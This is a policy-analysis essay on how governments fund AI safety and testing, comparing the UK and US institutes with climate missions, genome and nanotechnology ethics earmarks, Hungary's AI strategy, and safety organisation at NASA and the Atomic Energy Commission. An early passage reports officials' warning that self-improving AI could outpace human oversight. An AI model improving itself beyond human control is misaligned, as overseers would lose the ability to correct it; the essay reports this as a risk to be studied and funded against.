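On 29 November 2026 the institute's directors sent Prime Minister Andy Burnham a four-page assessment of the risks (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). He asked them to publish it the next day and quoted from it to a parliamentary committee.

The passages quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) are about control of AI. AI companies increasingly use their models to build the next ones, and the directors wrote that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and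 that there is no reliable evidence the techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems.

Directors of a testing institute stand to benefit when a prime minister finds their subject urgent. But they expressed considerable doubt about the main claim, and their warning that safety techniques may fail also reflects on their own research. The letter may have influenced later budgets, but it can't have caused the October increase, because it came a month afterwards. Private advice from the same people might have contributed to that increase.

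The letter is stronger evidence about the institute's remit. Twenty-one months after the change to "Security", its directors were advising the prime minister on one of the oldest worries in AI safety, and he wanted the public to read their advice. By then, the American center had stopped publishing its research.

Burnham's response gave the institute more to do. It is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. He also offered its expertise to other countries and independent evaluations to AI companies. The announcement contained no new money, so unless ministers add some, the £120 million will have to cover more work than it did when the Treasury announced it.

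### Why Britain's budget grew and America's didn't

Most of the funding gap between the two countries predates both renamings, since Britain started with £100 million and the American center with $10 million a year. After the renamings, both budgets were flat or slightly lower. A second difference appeared only in October 2026, 20 months after Kyle's statement, when Britain promised a substantial increase while the American increase remained a request.

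**Support from ministers** only partly explains the funding. Sunak, Keir Starmer and Burnham, prime ministers from two parties, all kept the institute going, and Starmer's ministers praised it while its budget was flat. In the United States, the Trump administration asked Congress for well over twice the center's existing budget, a larger proportional increase than Britain's if the £120 million covers three years. Judging by their budget requests, both governments wanted more testing.

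The British institute and the American center differed greatly in their ability to get money. In its memorandum, DSIT asks Parliament to approve £15.2 billion of capital spending, a category that includes research. The breakdown doesn't list the institute separately, and its £60 million is about 0.4% of the total. A British government with a majority can announce an increase and be almost certain that Parliament will approve it. In the United States, Congress set a specific cap on the center's funding and was still arguing over the next year's funding in December.

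The parliamentary system explains why Britain's increase was quick and fairly secure, but it doesn't explain why funding went up, since the same system let ministers cut the institute's funding from £66 million to £60 million with a line in a table. The system also gives MPs little power over the institute. In September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to the institute's director that a request for a meeting, made almost two months earlier, had been confirmed only that week.

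The parent department is a weak explanation, since both bodies began under departments concerned mainly with economic growth. In March 2026 Britain's AI minister said the institute worked with security experts to ensure that AI "delivers on its potential for UK growth" (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Closeness to the top of government may matter more. In July, according to Computer Weekly, the new Burnham government involved the Prime Minister's Office directly in AI policy and gave the AI minister a cabinet-level role. It also planned to abolish the technology department, without visible harm to the institute's funding. But the American center moved closer to the White House in 2026 and got less freedom and no confirmed money, so closeness helps only when the leader wants the testers' work.

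The quality of the institute's staff probably helped, since published results like theirs let a treasury see what it is paying for. In April 2026 they tested Anthropic's Mythos and found it substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model they had tested before, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026). Ministers wrote to business leaders about the threat on 15 April (Kendall and Jarvis's *AI cyber threats* (2026)). Two weeks later the technology secretary said that many countries wanted to learn from the institute (Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026)).

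Good staff are partly a result of money and an early start, though. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, tomsmilton argues that the institute became the developers' trusted partner for evaluating dangerous abilities because it was founded in 2023. A center with $10 million a year could not have hired a team of that size and seniority. Staff quality therefore helps explain why the gap lasted, but it explains little about how the gap began.

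**The incidents of 2026** fit the date of the British increase best, but not perfectly. Mythos alarmed ministers in April, yet the Treasury had added nothing to the department's settlement by late May. The security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models came after that. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham in September to back a ban on superintelligence, and that his government refused. The money came in the October Budget. Paying for more tests may have been the easiest response for a government that had turned down a ban, though this is a guess about motives.

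Burnham's arrival in July makes the cause harder to identify, because a new prime minister and chancellor might have changed the budget without any scare. The American case suggests fright alone wasn't enough, since Washington faced the same models and incidents. Most likely, the incidents gave a new British government a reason to spend more on testing, and the parliamentary system let it act within months.

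Sunak's government found £100 million in 2023 for work it openly called safety, so the word had not much hindered funding, at least in Britain. Supporters of the security view could still argue that the new name helped, because the Treasury listed the institute under "AI Security" when ministers were worried about hackers, and an "AI Safety Institute" might have looked slightly out of place there.

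## Do vague missions leave safety underfunded?

The American and British testing bodies are weak evidence about the effects of a vague mission, because each still had a fairly clear job after its government renamed it. The fuzzy-mission model predicts that an agency will put less effort into every task when outsiders can't tell which one it is pursuing, so an AI program with a vague mission might spend little on safety or anything else. The best evidence on vague missions comes from climate policy, where governments have launched dozens of missions and researchers have started to study how they work.

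### Climate missions without clear targets

The largest study, the OECD's *Mission-Oriented Innovation Policies for Net Zero*, found 148 missions in 23 countries that aimed to reduce greenhouse gas emissions or adapt to climate change, and analysed 101 of them. It recorded each mission's objectives, targets, funding and technologies in a database. It also includes case studies of 17 missions, based on documents and about 40 interviews with mission leaders and their partners.

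The researchers looked at whether the missions were doing things that should eventually produce results, such as agreeing on goals, coordinating ministries and attracting money. They didn't measure how far the missions had reduced emissions. Four-fifths of the missions had started between 2018 and 2021, too recently to show much effect. A mission also usually adds coordination to grants and programs that already exist, so a fair test would compare those programs with and without the mission, and nobody can observe both. In its summary, the OECD says that evidence of the missions' impact "remains largely anecdotal".

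Only about 38% of the missions had concrete, measurable targets, according to the OECD's chapter on results, though a table in the same chapter gives the share as half. By either figure, at least half of the missions began without a clear way to tell whether they had succeeded. The chapter also gives the number of missions with targets as 28, which looks like a misprint for 38 missions, since it says that 21 missions made up 55% of the group.

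Some governments named a broad challenge and left companies and researchers to propose the targets. Others couldn't get ministries and industries to agree on a number at the start, before the partners had built any trust. Many cited national emissions targets for 2030 or 2050 without working out what these required of their own industry. France's clean hydrogen strategy has precise targets, but two farming and food strategies under the same investment plan have none. The OECD sees this as a sign that the authorities responsible for industry, the environment and agriculture struggled to agree. Departments that disagree about AI would probably also find it easier to promise world leadership than to agree on how many safety tests to run.

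Monitoring was weak too. Missions didn't systematically use their roadmaps to check progress, and very few had been evaluated. The OECD compared the five most useful evaluations, most of which came only two or three years after launch. Sweden's programs had produced incremental innovations without changing whole systems. The Netherlands had so many interrelated missions that they confused people, and participants complained of "mission fatigue" from all the meetings. Norway's Pilot-E, in which three agencies jointly fund clean-energy projects, did better, with larger projects and modest coordination costs of about 15%.

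Many of the missions had no budget of their own and drew on several sources, according to the OECD's chapter on funding. Being a mission does seem to make funding more stable. Where data were available, 61% of missions had funding for more than four years, while most competitive research grants last three to five. But nearly all the money came from science and innovation budgets, and ministries for energy or transport seldom contributed any, although they joined the committees.

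AI safety could go underfunded if a science ministry names secure power grids and reliable hospital software among its goals, but expects the energy and health ministries to fund them from budgets that already have other uses. One remedy is a shared fund across ministries, which an OECD report describes as critical for scaling up missions.

### What practitioners and the EU report

People who work on missions describe even less clarity. In December 2021 the OECD and the Danish Design Center surveyed 227 people from 40 countries (OECD OPSI, *OECD Survey Says*). Of the 139 answers to the question about mission design, 25% reported a clearly defined target and 11% a clear plan for monitoring and evaluation (OECD and Danish Design Center, *Mission-oriented innovation needs assessment survey*, 2022). *Missions for governance* (Björk, Gronchi and colleagues, 2022) reports from the same survey that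 fewer than one in six had a dedicated structure for running the mission.

The organisers recruited respondents through newsletters and social media, so the sample was self-selected. The percentages are also shares of respondents, not missions, so a mission with five respondents counts five times. The low figures are believable mainly because OECD researchers, who examined the missions directly, found a similar lack of targets.

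Horizon Europe, the European Union's research program, has five Missions, which cover climate adaptation, cities, soil, oceans and cancer. In 2023 outside consultants studied each one through about 13 interviews, an online survey and workshops, and the European Commission added its own assessment. The Commission's resulting report, *EU Missions two years on* (2023), concluded that the Missions attracted "broad and enthusiastic communities of stakeholders" but still had problems with public awareness, governance and raising money from other sources.

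The Commission also considered the Missions on track for 2030, according to SwissCore's *Missions are on track to reach their 2030 goals*. This is hard to reconcile with the OECD's reading of the evaluation, which lists the lack of an appropriate monitoring system among the Missions' weaknesses. The Soil Mission also replaced its original goal, that 75% of soils would be healthy by 2030, with the much easier goal of 100 "living labs and lighthouses", which are sites for experiments and demonstrations. Officials can count sites more easily than they can measure soil, but the count doesn't show whether any soil improved. An AI mission could similarly replace a promise of fewer harmful failures with a promise of more published tests.

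The Cities Mission had little funding for its goal of making 112 cities climate neutral by 2030. Its budget for 2021 to 2023 was €360 million, all from Horizon Europe, or about €3 million per city. The OECD notes that the money mainly paid for a common planning process and advice, in the hope that cities would then find investors.

Little seems to have improved since. A European Commission document (2025) on a European Parliament resolution lists the point that implementation of the missions hadn't changed significantly since the Commission's communication. The European Court of Auditors plans a report for 2027 on the governance of Horizon Europe as a whole.

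This evidence measures how well missions deliver their main goal. It doesn't cover safety, so we can't use it to judge whether, for example, a carbon storage mission spends enough on checking for leaks.

These studies come closest to answering this question when they discuss secondary goals. Besides their climate goals, 70% of the OECD's missions had economic goals and 55% had wider environmental ones. The OECD warns that bargaining to win more ministries' support can dilute a mission, either by adding goals or by making the existing ones "wide and vague". Safety could be added to an AI mission in this way, to win one department's support. But a list of a mission's goals doesn't show how much money each received.

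### Old programs under a new label

Vagueness also makes mission-washing easier. Björk and colleagues suggest that because the idea of a mission is ambiguous, officials might not know what it requires of them, so they make small adjustments to their existing tools and describe the result as transformative. The OECD complains that "mission-oriented" has become a buzzword in some fields, which made it harder for its researchers to decide which programs to include.

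Most missions run on grants and schemes that existed before them, and new, mission-specific instruments are rare, according to a later OECD report. Reusing a scheme is often sensible, though, and can still change who gets the money. Czech officials, for example, give a bonus to proposals relevant to a mission, which makes them more likely to win funding. To identify mission-washing, one would have to check whether the selection rules, the managers or the amount of funding changed after the announcement.

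Germany is a more doubtful case. Its mission to achieve "substantial" greenhouse gas neutrality in industry had a budget of €6.25 billion a year on paper. The OECD warns against taking such figures at face value, because large missions often add up programs that remain mostly independent of each other. France's hydrogen strategy, which has precise targets, spends a little over €1 billion a year, much of it on subsidies to get companies to use hydrogen. These budgets don't show whether clear targets attract money, but Germany's shows that a loosely worded mission can have a very large budget, at least officially.

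Mission-washing, in which a government gives its existing AI programs a grand new name and changes nothing else, also complicates the case against vague missions. Safety funding will presumably stay where it was, and a critic might blame the vague mission for a shortage that began years earlier. Spending figures from before the announcement would show whether the shortage came first, but governments have little reason to publish them alongside a new strategy.

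### Money reserved for side effects

Governments have sometimes reserved money for studying a program's side effects so that this work didn't have to compete with the main goal for funding. The Human Genome Project, which ran from 1990 to 2003, had a very clear goal, which was to read the full sequence of human DNA. That goal didn't cover genetic discrimination or patient privacy, but James Watson, who first led the project at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), wanted researchers to study such problems from the start. NIH reserved 3% of its genome budget for ethical, legal and social questions and soon raised this to 5%, which Congress made the legal minimum in 1993. The Energy Department, NIH's partner in the project, reserved about 3%.

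The US National Nanotechnology Initiative coordinates federal research on materials and devices a few billionths of a metre in size. It made responsible development one of its four goals but set no percentage of funding for it. From 2005 the government reported each year how much the participating agencies spent on research into environmental, health and safety risks.

The genome amounts in this table come from applying the official percentages to NIH's rounded budgets, so actual spending may have differed a little.

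| Program | Fiscal year | Total | For side effects | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genome research at NIH | 1990 | $60 million | $2 million | 3% |
| Genome research at NIH | 2003 | $370 million | $18 million | 5% |
| Nanotechnology Initiative | 2006 | $1.35 billion | $38 million | 2.8% |
| Nanotechnology Initiative | 2008 | $1.55 billion | $68 million | 4.4% |
| Nanotechnology Initiative | 2012 | $1.86 billion | about $100 million | 5–6% |

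The spending produced results in both programs. The genome grants built a field of research on consent, privacy and genetic testing that barely existed before. In 2008 Congress banned health insurers and employers from discriminating based on genetic information, a problem that researchers in the program had studied since the early 1990s. The ban came five years after the project ended, and many other groups had lobbied for it, so the program deserves only part of the credit. The nanotechnology results were closer to what people usually mean by safety. The federal institute for workplace safety recommended exposure limits for very fine titanium dioxide in 2011 and for carbon nanotubes in 2013.

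In 1992 a House committee complained that the genome program had no adequate way to turn its studies into policy. Scholars could publish excellent work on discrimination while the laboratories carried on sequencing and Congress did nothing. Funding this work separately prevents laboratory directors from spending the money on more sequencing machines, but it also gives them little reason to read the results.

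French climate policy partly solves this problem, though for basic research rather than safety. According to the OECD, exploratory research programs have their own budgets and scientific coordinators, and each program and the strategy it supports have seats in each other's governing bodies. An AI testing institute could have the same arrangement with a government's computing program.

The nanotechnology figures overstated spending on risk research because they included projects with other aims. In a 2008 report, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs, found that 22 of the 119 projects counted as risk research in 2006, with about 18% of the money, were not mainly about the risks of nanotechnology. Many were about using nanotechnology to clean up pollution or detect hazards. Removing them lowers the share for 2006 from 2.8% to 2.3%. The British biosecurity laboratory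 is hard to classify for the same reason, since it uses AI against other dangers.

A required minimum can also become a maximum. NIH's spending stayed close to the 5% that the law required, even as sequencing became cheaper and the social questions, once theoretical, began to arise in hospitals. The nanotechnology share had no required minimum and roughly doubled in six years. Part of that rise followed a 2008 study in mice, which suggested that long carbon nanotubes could damage the body in the way asbestos does. Sceptics of stated missions would expect this, because the program already had the goal of responsible development and the scare was new. Two programs are too few to conclude that earmarks hold spending down, and the genome share might have shrunk without one.

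Money can also stay unspent after a government has reserved it. Ireland's research funder ran a competition for projects to reduce emissions and announced a €1 million bonus for any project that removed carbon dioxide from the air. It never awarded the bonus, according to the OECD. A safety earmark could fail in the same way if too few qualified people applied for it. Denmark's carbon capture mission kept a more flexible reserve, holding back DKK 80 million of its DKK 200 million for projects that nobody had yet proposed. This seems well suited to AI, where new models may have dangers that the existing budget doesn't cover, but Denmark had to change the law to do it.

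Reserving a fixed percentage for safety would affect national AI programs differently. Three per cent of the IndiaAI Mission would be ₹311 crore, about 15 times the budget of its safety pillar. Five per cent of Canada's 2024 package would be C$120 million, more than double what its safety institute received. But 5% of Britain's £2 billion would be £100 million, and the UK institute was already due to get £240 million. If the Treasury had treated 5% as the normal amount, the institute would have lost more than half its funding.

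### Following the money in Hungary

Hungary's AI strategy, published in 2020 and running to 2030, is one of the few whose funding someone has tried to trace goal by goal. Ferenczy (2025), in *Hungary and AI Efforts and Opportunities in Comparison to Singapore*, selected 22 of the strategy's 71 goals and searched public records for what had happened to each by February 2025. He also interviewed the president of the country's AI Coalition and the chief strategic adviser to its AI commissioner.

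Ferenczy estimates AI-related public investment at €4.65 billion, but he found open financial data for only half of the 22 goals he examined. Three projects accounted for 98% of the funding he could document, leaving roughly €90 million for everything else. He chose the 22 goals because they were relevant, specific and measurable. The other 49 are presumably vaguer on average, and their funding may be even harder to find.

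Two of the 22 goals resemble safety work. One was a centre for AI regulation and ethics, due by October 2020. Eötvös Loránd University in Budapest set up a department for this, but Ferenczy found no website, publication or other product. The other was a system for rating health care apps that analyse data, due by June 2021. Nearly four years after that deadline, he found no sign of a rating or certification scheme, although the government had launched a tender worth about €160 million to digitise the health sector.

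The strategy's computing goal fared better. It called for a supercomputer with a capacity of 5 petaflops by March 2022. The government paid about €17.6 million for one, which was running by the end of 2022. In June, before it started up, the government announced a second one four times as powerful. The multitask model would predict this, since anyone can check whether a supercomputer exists and how fast it is. The ethics centre also had a deadline, but its task was to provide and coordinate experts, and a department that existed mostly on paper could arguably satisfy that.

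Other numerical goals went badly, however, which suggests that setting a number makes failure easier to see but doesn't prevent it. The strategy promised to train 100,000 people in AI basics, and Ferenczy couldn't find out how many had finished. The campaign's web address lapsed, and a gambling company took it over and kept the old design and logos. The country had installed about 800,000 smart electricity meters by early 2024, against a goal of around 4.7 million by 2030.

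Some goals were too vague for anyone to judge whether they had been met. Hungary's strategy set a goal of equipping the country's main roads with "self-driving" infrastructure by 2025, but it didn't define the term, and no accepted standard exists. The government has since paid for sensors along one motorway corridor, which it could call either a success or a first step.

The Hungarian evidence has a serious gap because Ferenczy worked mostly from public documents. The ethics department may have advised ministries without publishing anything, and its budget is unknown. Ministry reorganisations also fragmented the work, which could have hurt the centre regardless of how it was described in the strategy.

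### Three faults that look alike

A vague main goal, a safety goal without funding, and funding that nobody can trace are different problems with different remedies, though all three make a government look from outside as if it doesn't care about safety. The evidence that they leave safety underfunded is much better for some than for others.

A vague main goal has the weakest link to underfunding. The climate studies show that vague goals are common and often come with poor monitoring, but they don't compare safety spending under vague and clear goals. A clear goal didn't secure money for ethics in the Human Genome Project, which would have set none aside if Watson hadn't wanted to. Hungary's supercomputer also suggests that the clear parts of a program can do well while its ethics centre disappears from view. If a government replaced its promise to "lead the world in AI" with a target for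 chips, its mission would be clearer, but its safety testers might be worse off.

Setting a safety goal without reserving money for it has the strongest link to underfunding, although this is partly true by definition. The more useful finding is that naming safety as a goal often brings in little money. India made safety a pillar and gave it 0.2% of the budget, and Hungary's two safety goals produced nothing an outsider could find. In the genome program, officials reserved a percentage of the budget for work on side effects and funded it every year until the project ended. Nanotechnology is a partial exception, because its spending on risks grew without any fixed share. A government willing to reserve money probably already cares more about the problem, so the earmark can't explain all of the spending.

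Untraceable spending prevents anyone from noticing a shortage of safety funding, though it doesn't directly cause one. The American auditors could correct the nanotechnology figure because agencies had listed the projects behind it. In Hungary, nobody outside the government can say whether the ethics centre had too little money, spent it badly or did good work in private. The strategy was supposed to be reviewed every two years, which might have answered the question, but Ferenczy reports that no review has taken place since 2020.

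## What a dominant goal did to safety at NASA and the Atomic Energy Commission

In 1961, President Kennedy set the Apollo program a specific goal, to land on the Moon within the decade. NASA, the American space agency, then had only 15 minutes' experience of human space flight. Ten years later, the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had an almost equally specific goal, to demonstrate a working reactor of a new kind by 1980. Both agencies left good records of what happened to safety work while they pursued these goals.

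The records on NASA and the Atomic Energy Commission are detailed mainly because things went wrong. Investigators write hundreds of pages about a lost spacecraft but very little about a demanding program that was run carefully and hurt nobody, so these cases probably make dominant goals look more dangerous than they usually are.

### Apollo and the fire of 1967

Kennedy's goal included the crew's safe return, whereas most AI strategies make no such commitment to their testers. Even so, NASA didn't develop a strong safety organisation. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes a reliability office, funded by the human space flight program, that had disappeared from NASA's organisation charts by 1963. After that, contractors and project offices checked risks in what the board calls a "loose federation".

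In January 1967 a fire killed three astronauts in their capsule during a launch rehearsal. The cabin held pressurized pure oxygen and a lot of flammable material. The hatch opened inward, so the crew couldn't get out. NASA hadn't classed the test as hazardous, because the rocket had no fuel in it.

After the fire, Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel to review hazards and safety standards. The panel could have up to nine members, at most four of them from NASA. Congress also required NASA to set up separate safety offices at headquarters and at the human space flight centers. Engineers tested materials for flammability, burned full-size mock-ups of the cabin, replaced the pure oxygen used on the launch pad with a mixture containing nitrogen, and designed a hatch that opened outward within seconds. No Apollo crew flew for about 20 months, but NASA still landed on the Moon in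 July 1969, five months before the deadline.

The deadline therefore didn't stop NASA from spending time and money on safety, and may have helped. Losing a second crew could have ended the program, so even managers who cared only about beating the Soviet Union had good reason to pay for a better hatch. That reason became obvious only after three astronauts had died, but the case still fits the security view of safety spending fairly well.

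The new safety offices' funding was tied to the programs they were supposed to oversee, a flaw that did little visible harm at the time.

### The Shuttle's schedule

The Space Shuttle had a different goal, cheap and routine access to space. According to the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986), NASA was trying to reach 24 flights a year, mainly to lower the cost of each one. It never reached its planned rate. The committee admitted that Congress and the White House had helped create the pressure to fly more often, and found that contracts rewarded companies mostly for meeting cost and schedule requirements. Launches are easy to count, so the multitask model would predict that work that was harder to count would suffer.

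The shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) titled its chapter on safety "The Silent Safety Program". The evening before launch, engineers and managers held a teleconference about the effect of cold weather on the O-rings, and nobody thought to invite a safety representative.

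NASA had few safety staff to invite. Its Chief Engineer had overall responsibility for safety, reliability and quality, with a staff of 20. One of them spent 25% of his time on these aspects of the Shuttle and another spent 10%, together about a third of one full-time job. At two of the main space centers, safety and quality staff worked under the managers whose hardware or operations they checked. At the Marshall center, which was responsible for the boosters, the number of safety and quality staff fell while the flight rate rose.

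Better staffing might have helped, because the warning was in NASA's own data, which nobody had assembled. On the first nine Shuttle flights, engineers found one problem with the O-rings in these joints. From the tenth flight to the twenty-fifth, which was Challenger's last, more than half the missions had at least one. Marshall's director of quality told the commission that once somebody assembled the data, it "just jumps off the page".

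The Rogers Commission found that staff reductions at Marshall and headquarters had "seriously limited" NASA's safety and quality functions. The House Committee on Science and Technology was more cautious, writing that a disproportionate cut "may have occurred", and NASA told the committee that its staffing had been adequate. Newspapers reported in 1986 that NASA had cut its safety and quality staff by about 71% after 1970. This figure is widely repeated, but it does not appear in the commission's chapter on safety.

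If the 71% figure is right, safety staff fell both in number and as a share of NASA's workforce, since the whole civil service workforce shrank by only about 30% between 1970 and 1985. But a count of civil servants leaves out contractors' safety staff, so it would overstate the loss if contractors had taken over some of the work. The direction of the change is well established despite this uncertainty about its exact size.

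The two investigations also disagreed about how much the safety staff mattered. The commission thought that an effective safety organisation could have prevented the accident. The House committee agreed that the safety program was "grossly inadequate", but blamed the accident mainly on years of poor technical judgment by senior people at NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters. In August 1985 Thiokol's engineers had briefed NASA headquarters on the O-rings in detail, and nobody at the meeting recommended grounding the fleet. NASA chose a 27-month program of repairs and kept flying. On the committee's account, a bigger safety budget would have produced better warnings for people who had already been warned about the O-rings.

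### Buying safety from the people you pay

The Rogers Commission recommended a safety office that was independent of the programs and had direct authority throughout the agency. NASA created an office whose head reported directly to the administrator. But the Columbia Accident Investigation Board later found that the head never got direct authority over safety work at the space centers, and that the centers' safety staff still depended on other programs for money.

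In 1990 Congress's auditors recommended centralising the funding for NASA's safety organisations. Safety offices at the centers were getting most of their money from the activities they oversaw. NASA didn't adopt the recommendation, and in 2003 the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that Shuttle managers were still "buying" safety services from the centers. A program with less money could buy fewer of these services, and the safety experts' jobs depended on the programs they oversaw.

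The end of the Cold War removed the rivalry that had justified human space flight, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board saw no equally strong political goal to replace it. Over about a decade, the Shuttle program's budget lost 40% of its purchasing power. NASA moved some of the Shuttle's money to the International Space Station, which was over budget, and handed much of the Shuttle's safety work to a contractor. It also cut mandatory inspection points by more than half.

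NASA then had a new deadline for the space station. It wanted to launch a connecting module called Node 2 in February 2004, and the schedule had no slack left. In October 2002 a large piece of insulating foam came off a shuttle's fuel tank and hit part of a booster. Managers set the deadline for dealing with the problem after the next launch, then postponed it until after the following one, Columbia's launch in January 2003. Foam struck Columbia's wing 82 seconds after launch, and the shuttle broke up on its way home, killing all seven astronauts.

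The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA, under pressure to reduce costs, "attacked its own safety system", as it had before Challenger. Before both accidents, managers also reversed the burden of proof. Worried engineers had to show that flying was unsafe, although NASA had never paid for the tests that might have shown it.

Both clear and vague goals harmed safety in the Shuttle program. It had precise launch dates, which crowded out safety, and no agreed national purpose, which made it hard to get more money from Congress. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board listed both schedule pressure and "lack of an agreed national vision" among the causes of the accident. Apollo's goal was at least as demanding as the Shuttle's, but it came with far more money.

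A run of successful flights also made the cuts look harmless. The Challenger accident followed 24 successful missions, and NASA then flew another 87 before losing Columbia. If cutting a check doubled the chance of losing a shuttle on each flight from 1 in 100 to 1 in 50, the chance of 24 successes in a row would fall only from 79% to 62%. A manager who cut the check would probably see no accident in those 24 flights, and could sincerely report that the agency hadn't needed it.

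### Programs that kept the money separate

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared NASA with organisations that ran comparable risks and had better records. One was Naval Reactors, which oversees nuclear propulsion for American warships and had gone more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Another was SUBSAFE, a submarine safety program the Navy started two months after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963. In both programs, the managers who worry about cost and schedule don't control safety requirements or the money for enforcing them. The board described SUBSAFE as relatively immune to budget pressure.

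The closest thing to a numerical comparison comes from the Air Force, which paid a separate non-profit, the Aerospace Corporation, to verify that each rocket was ready. Air Force launches failed 2.9% of the time, against 14.6% for commercial launches. Some of the gap may come from differences other than independent checking, such as better-tested rockets or customers willing to pay more.

These military programs show that a mission of national power can coexist with expensive precautions. They also complicate the advice to create a separate safety office. At Naval Reactors, the engineers who set the technical requirements are responsible for safety, and outside checkers supplement them. NASA had many safety offices, but the Navy's engineers had money that a program manager couldn't take away and the power to refuse a waiver.

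### The Atomic Energy Commission's two jobs

At the AEC, one official controlled both the agency's favoured project and the safety research that might slow other projects down. A 1954 law required the agency to encourage private nuclear power and also to protect the public from its dangers. In 1961 the commissioners separated the staff who licensed reactors from the staff who developed them, but they left safety research with the developers.

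Milton Shaw, an engineer who had come from Naval Reactors, headed reactor development from late 1964. His priority was the breeder, a reactor that makes more fuel than it uses. President Nixon endorsed it in June 1971 and promised a demonstration plant by 1980. Shaw regarded ordinary water-cooled reactors as a mature technology whose makers should deal with the remaining problems. Licensing staff who wanted an experiment on water reactors had to ask his division for it.

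They had good reason to ask, since utilities were ordering much larger plants. If a main pipe breaks in a water-cooled reactor, the water escapes and the chain reaction stops, but the fuel keeps producing heat. Just after shutdown it gives off 6% to 7% of full power, which in a large plant is about 200 megawatts. Without water the fuel can melt and might break through the containment building. Emergency cooling systems are supposed to replace the water before the fuel melts. By the late 1960s the argument that a large reactor was safe depended heavily on these systems working.

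Researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling in a small model with electric heaters instead of nuclear fuel. In tests in late 1970 and early 1971, most of the emergency water flowed out through the break without reaching the heaters. The model was a poor copy of a real plant, so the result didn't prove that real systems would fail, but it made a realistic test urgent. The AEC had planned one, the Loss-of-Fluid Test, in 1963, but its first run with a nuclear core didn't happen until December 1978.

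In the early 1970s all reactor safety research cost tens of millions of dollars a year, while the breeder program cost well over $100 million a year, rising to several hundred million by the middle of the decade. A precise yearly comparison is difficult because the AEC's totals for reactor safety research included work on the breeder's own safety. Building reactors normally costs far more than studying them, just as buying supercomputers costs far more than testing models. The licensing staff's complaint was about control, since the man who decided whether their experiments went ahead had a deadline to meet for the breeder.

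The conflict became public at hearings that the AEC itself called. In June 1971 it issued interim rules for emergency cooling, and in January 1972 it opened hearings on them, perhaps hoping to settle the matter once instead of at every new plant. The hearings took 125 days over about a year and a half and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. Critics from the Union of Concerned Scientists, which wanted stricter rules, questioned the AEC's witnesses. Under questioning, several experts from the AEC's own laboratories and licensing staff said they doubted the calculations behind the rules. The final rules lowered the temperature limit for the metal around the fuel from 2,300°F to 2,200°F.

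Alvin Weinberg, the longtime director of the AEC's Oak Ridge laboratory, pressed for more attention to reactor safety and lost his post in the early 1970s, which gave other doubters reason to keep quiet. He said that nuclear scientists had made a "Faustian bargain" with society, a remark the Columbia Accident Investigation Board quoted three decades later in its report on the Shuttle.

In 1973 Dixy Lee Ray, the AEC's new chair, moved safety research out of Shaw's division, and he resigned. The next year Congress abolished the AEC. It gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which the law required to have a research office, and gave reactor development to a separate energy agency. One reason for the split was distrust of the AEC's double role in developing and regulating reactors. Another was the oil embargo of 1973, after which the White House wanted a single agency to develop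 every kind of energy. Reactor inspectors did not fit in an agency that also promoted coal and solar power.

After the split, funding for safety research grew through the late 1970s, rose again after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, and peaked in the early 1980s. The split doesn't explain all of the increase, since more reactors were opening, the hearings had embarrassed the government, and Ray's change came before the new law. But the regulator could now order an experiment without asking the people who ran the breeder program.

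The extra money produced some reassuring results. In the long-delayed test, the fuel stayed cooler than the official calculations had predicted. But much of the research was about sudden breaks in large pipes, which had been the subject of the hearings. The accident at Three Mile Island, three months after the test's first nuclear run, involved a slow leak through a stuck valve, and the operators misread their instruments and turned down the emergency cooling. The independent budget had increased safety research without ensuring that the money went to the right kind.

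### Who paid, what failure cost, and who would notice

| Program | Who controlled the safety money | What a failure would cost the program | How easily people would notice trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo after the fire | The human space flight program | The deadline, and perhaps the whole program | A dead crew at once |
| Shuttle | Mostly the programs under review | Years without flights | A lost shuttle at once, but damaged O-rings and foam strikes looked routine |
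| AEC water reactors | The division that was developing the breeder | Little in the short run, since utilities owned the plants | Poorly, since a cooling system could be useless for years without anyone needing it |
| Navy submarines | Technical authorities separate from program managers | A submarine and its crew | A sinking at once |

Control of the money can't be the whole explanation, because Apollo's safety offices depended on their programs for money much as the Shuttle's did. This dependence seems to do the most harm when a program is short of money and its managers need something to cut. The cost of failure didn't reliably protect safety either, since a large loss deters managers only if they believe it could happen. Recovering from Challenger cost the country $12 billion, including a replacement shuttle, yet NASA cut safety staff again within a decade.

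The AEC resembles a national AI program more closely than NASA does in one respect, because people outside the program bear much of the harm. Astronauts died in NASA's own vehicles, and their deaths stopped its flights. In 1957 Congress capped liability for a reactor accident at $560 million, most of it payable by the government, so a utility's neighbours would have borne any losses above that. If an AI model helps a criminal shut down a hospital, the hospital and its patients suffer, while the ministry that promoted AI adoption keeps its budget and its target. Investigators may never learn that a model was involved.

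However, governments mostly don't build the most capable AI systems. They pay for computers, testing and the adoption of AI, while companies design the models and decide when to release them. The nearest equivalent to NASA's safety offices is therefore a safety team inside an AI company. That team depends on the managers whose product it may delay for both money and computing. If a company cut its safety team as NASA cut its safety offices, the cut would not appear in any national budget.

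Public testing institutes are in a better position, since no developer can cut their funding. But the same ministers often answer for both AI growth and AI testing, which was the AEC's other problem, and doubts about the American center's independence stem partly from this overlap. Like the AEC's licensing staff, public testers also depend on something others control, in their case access to unreleased models.

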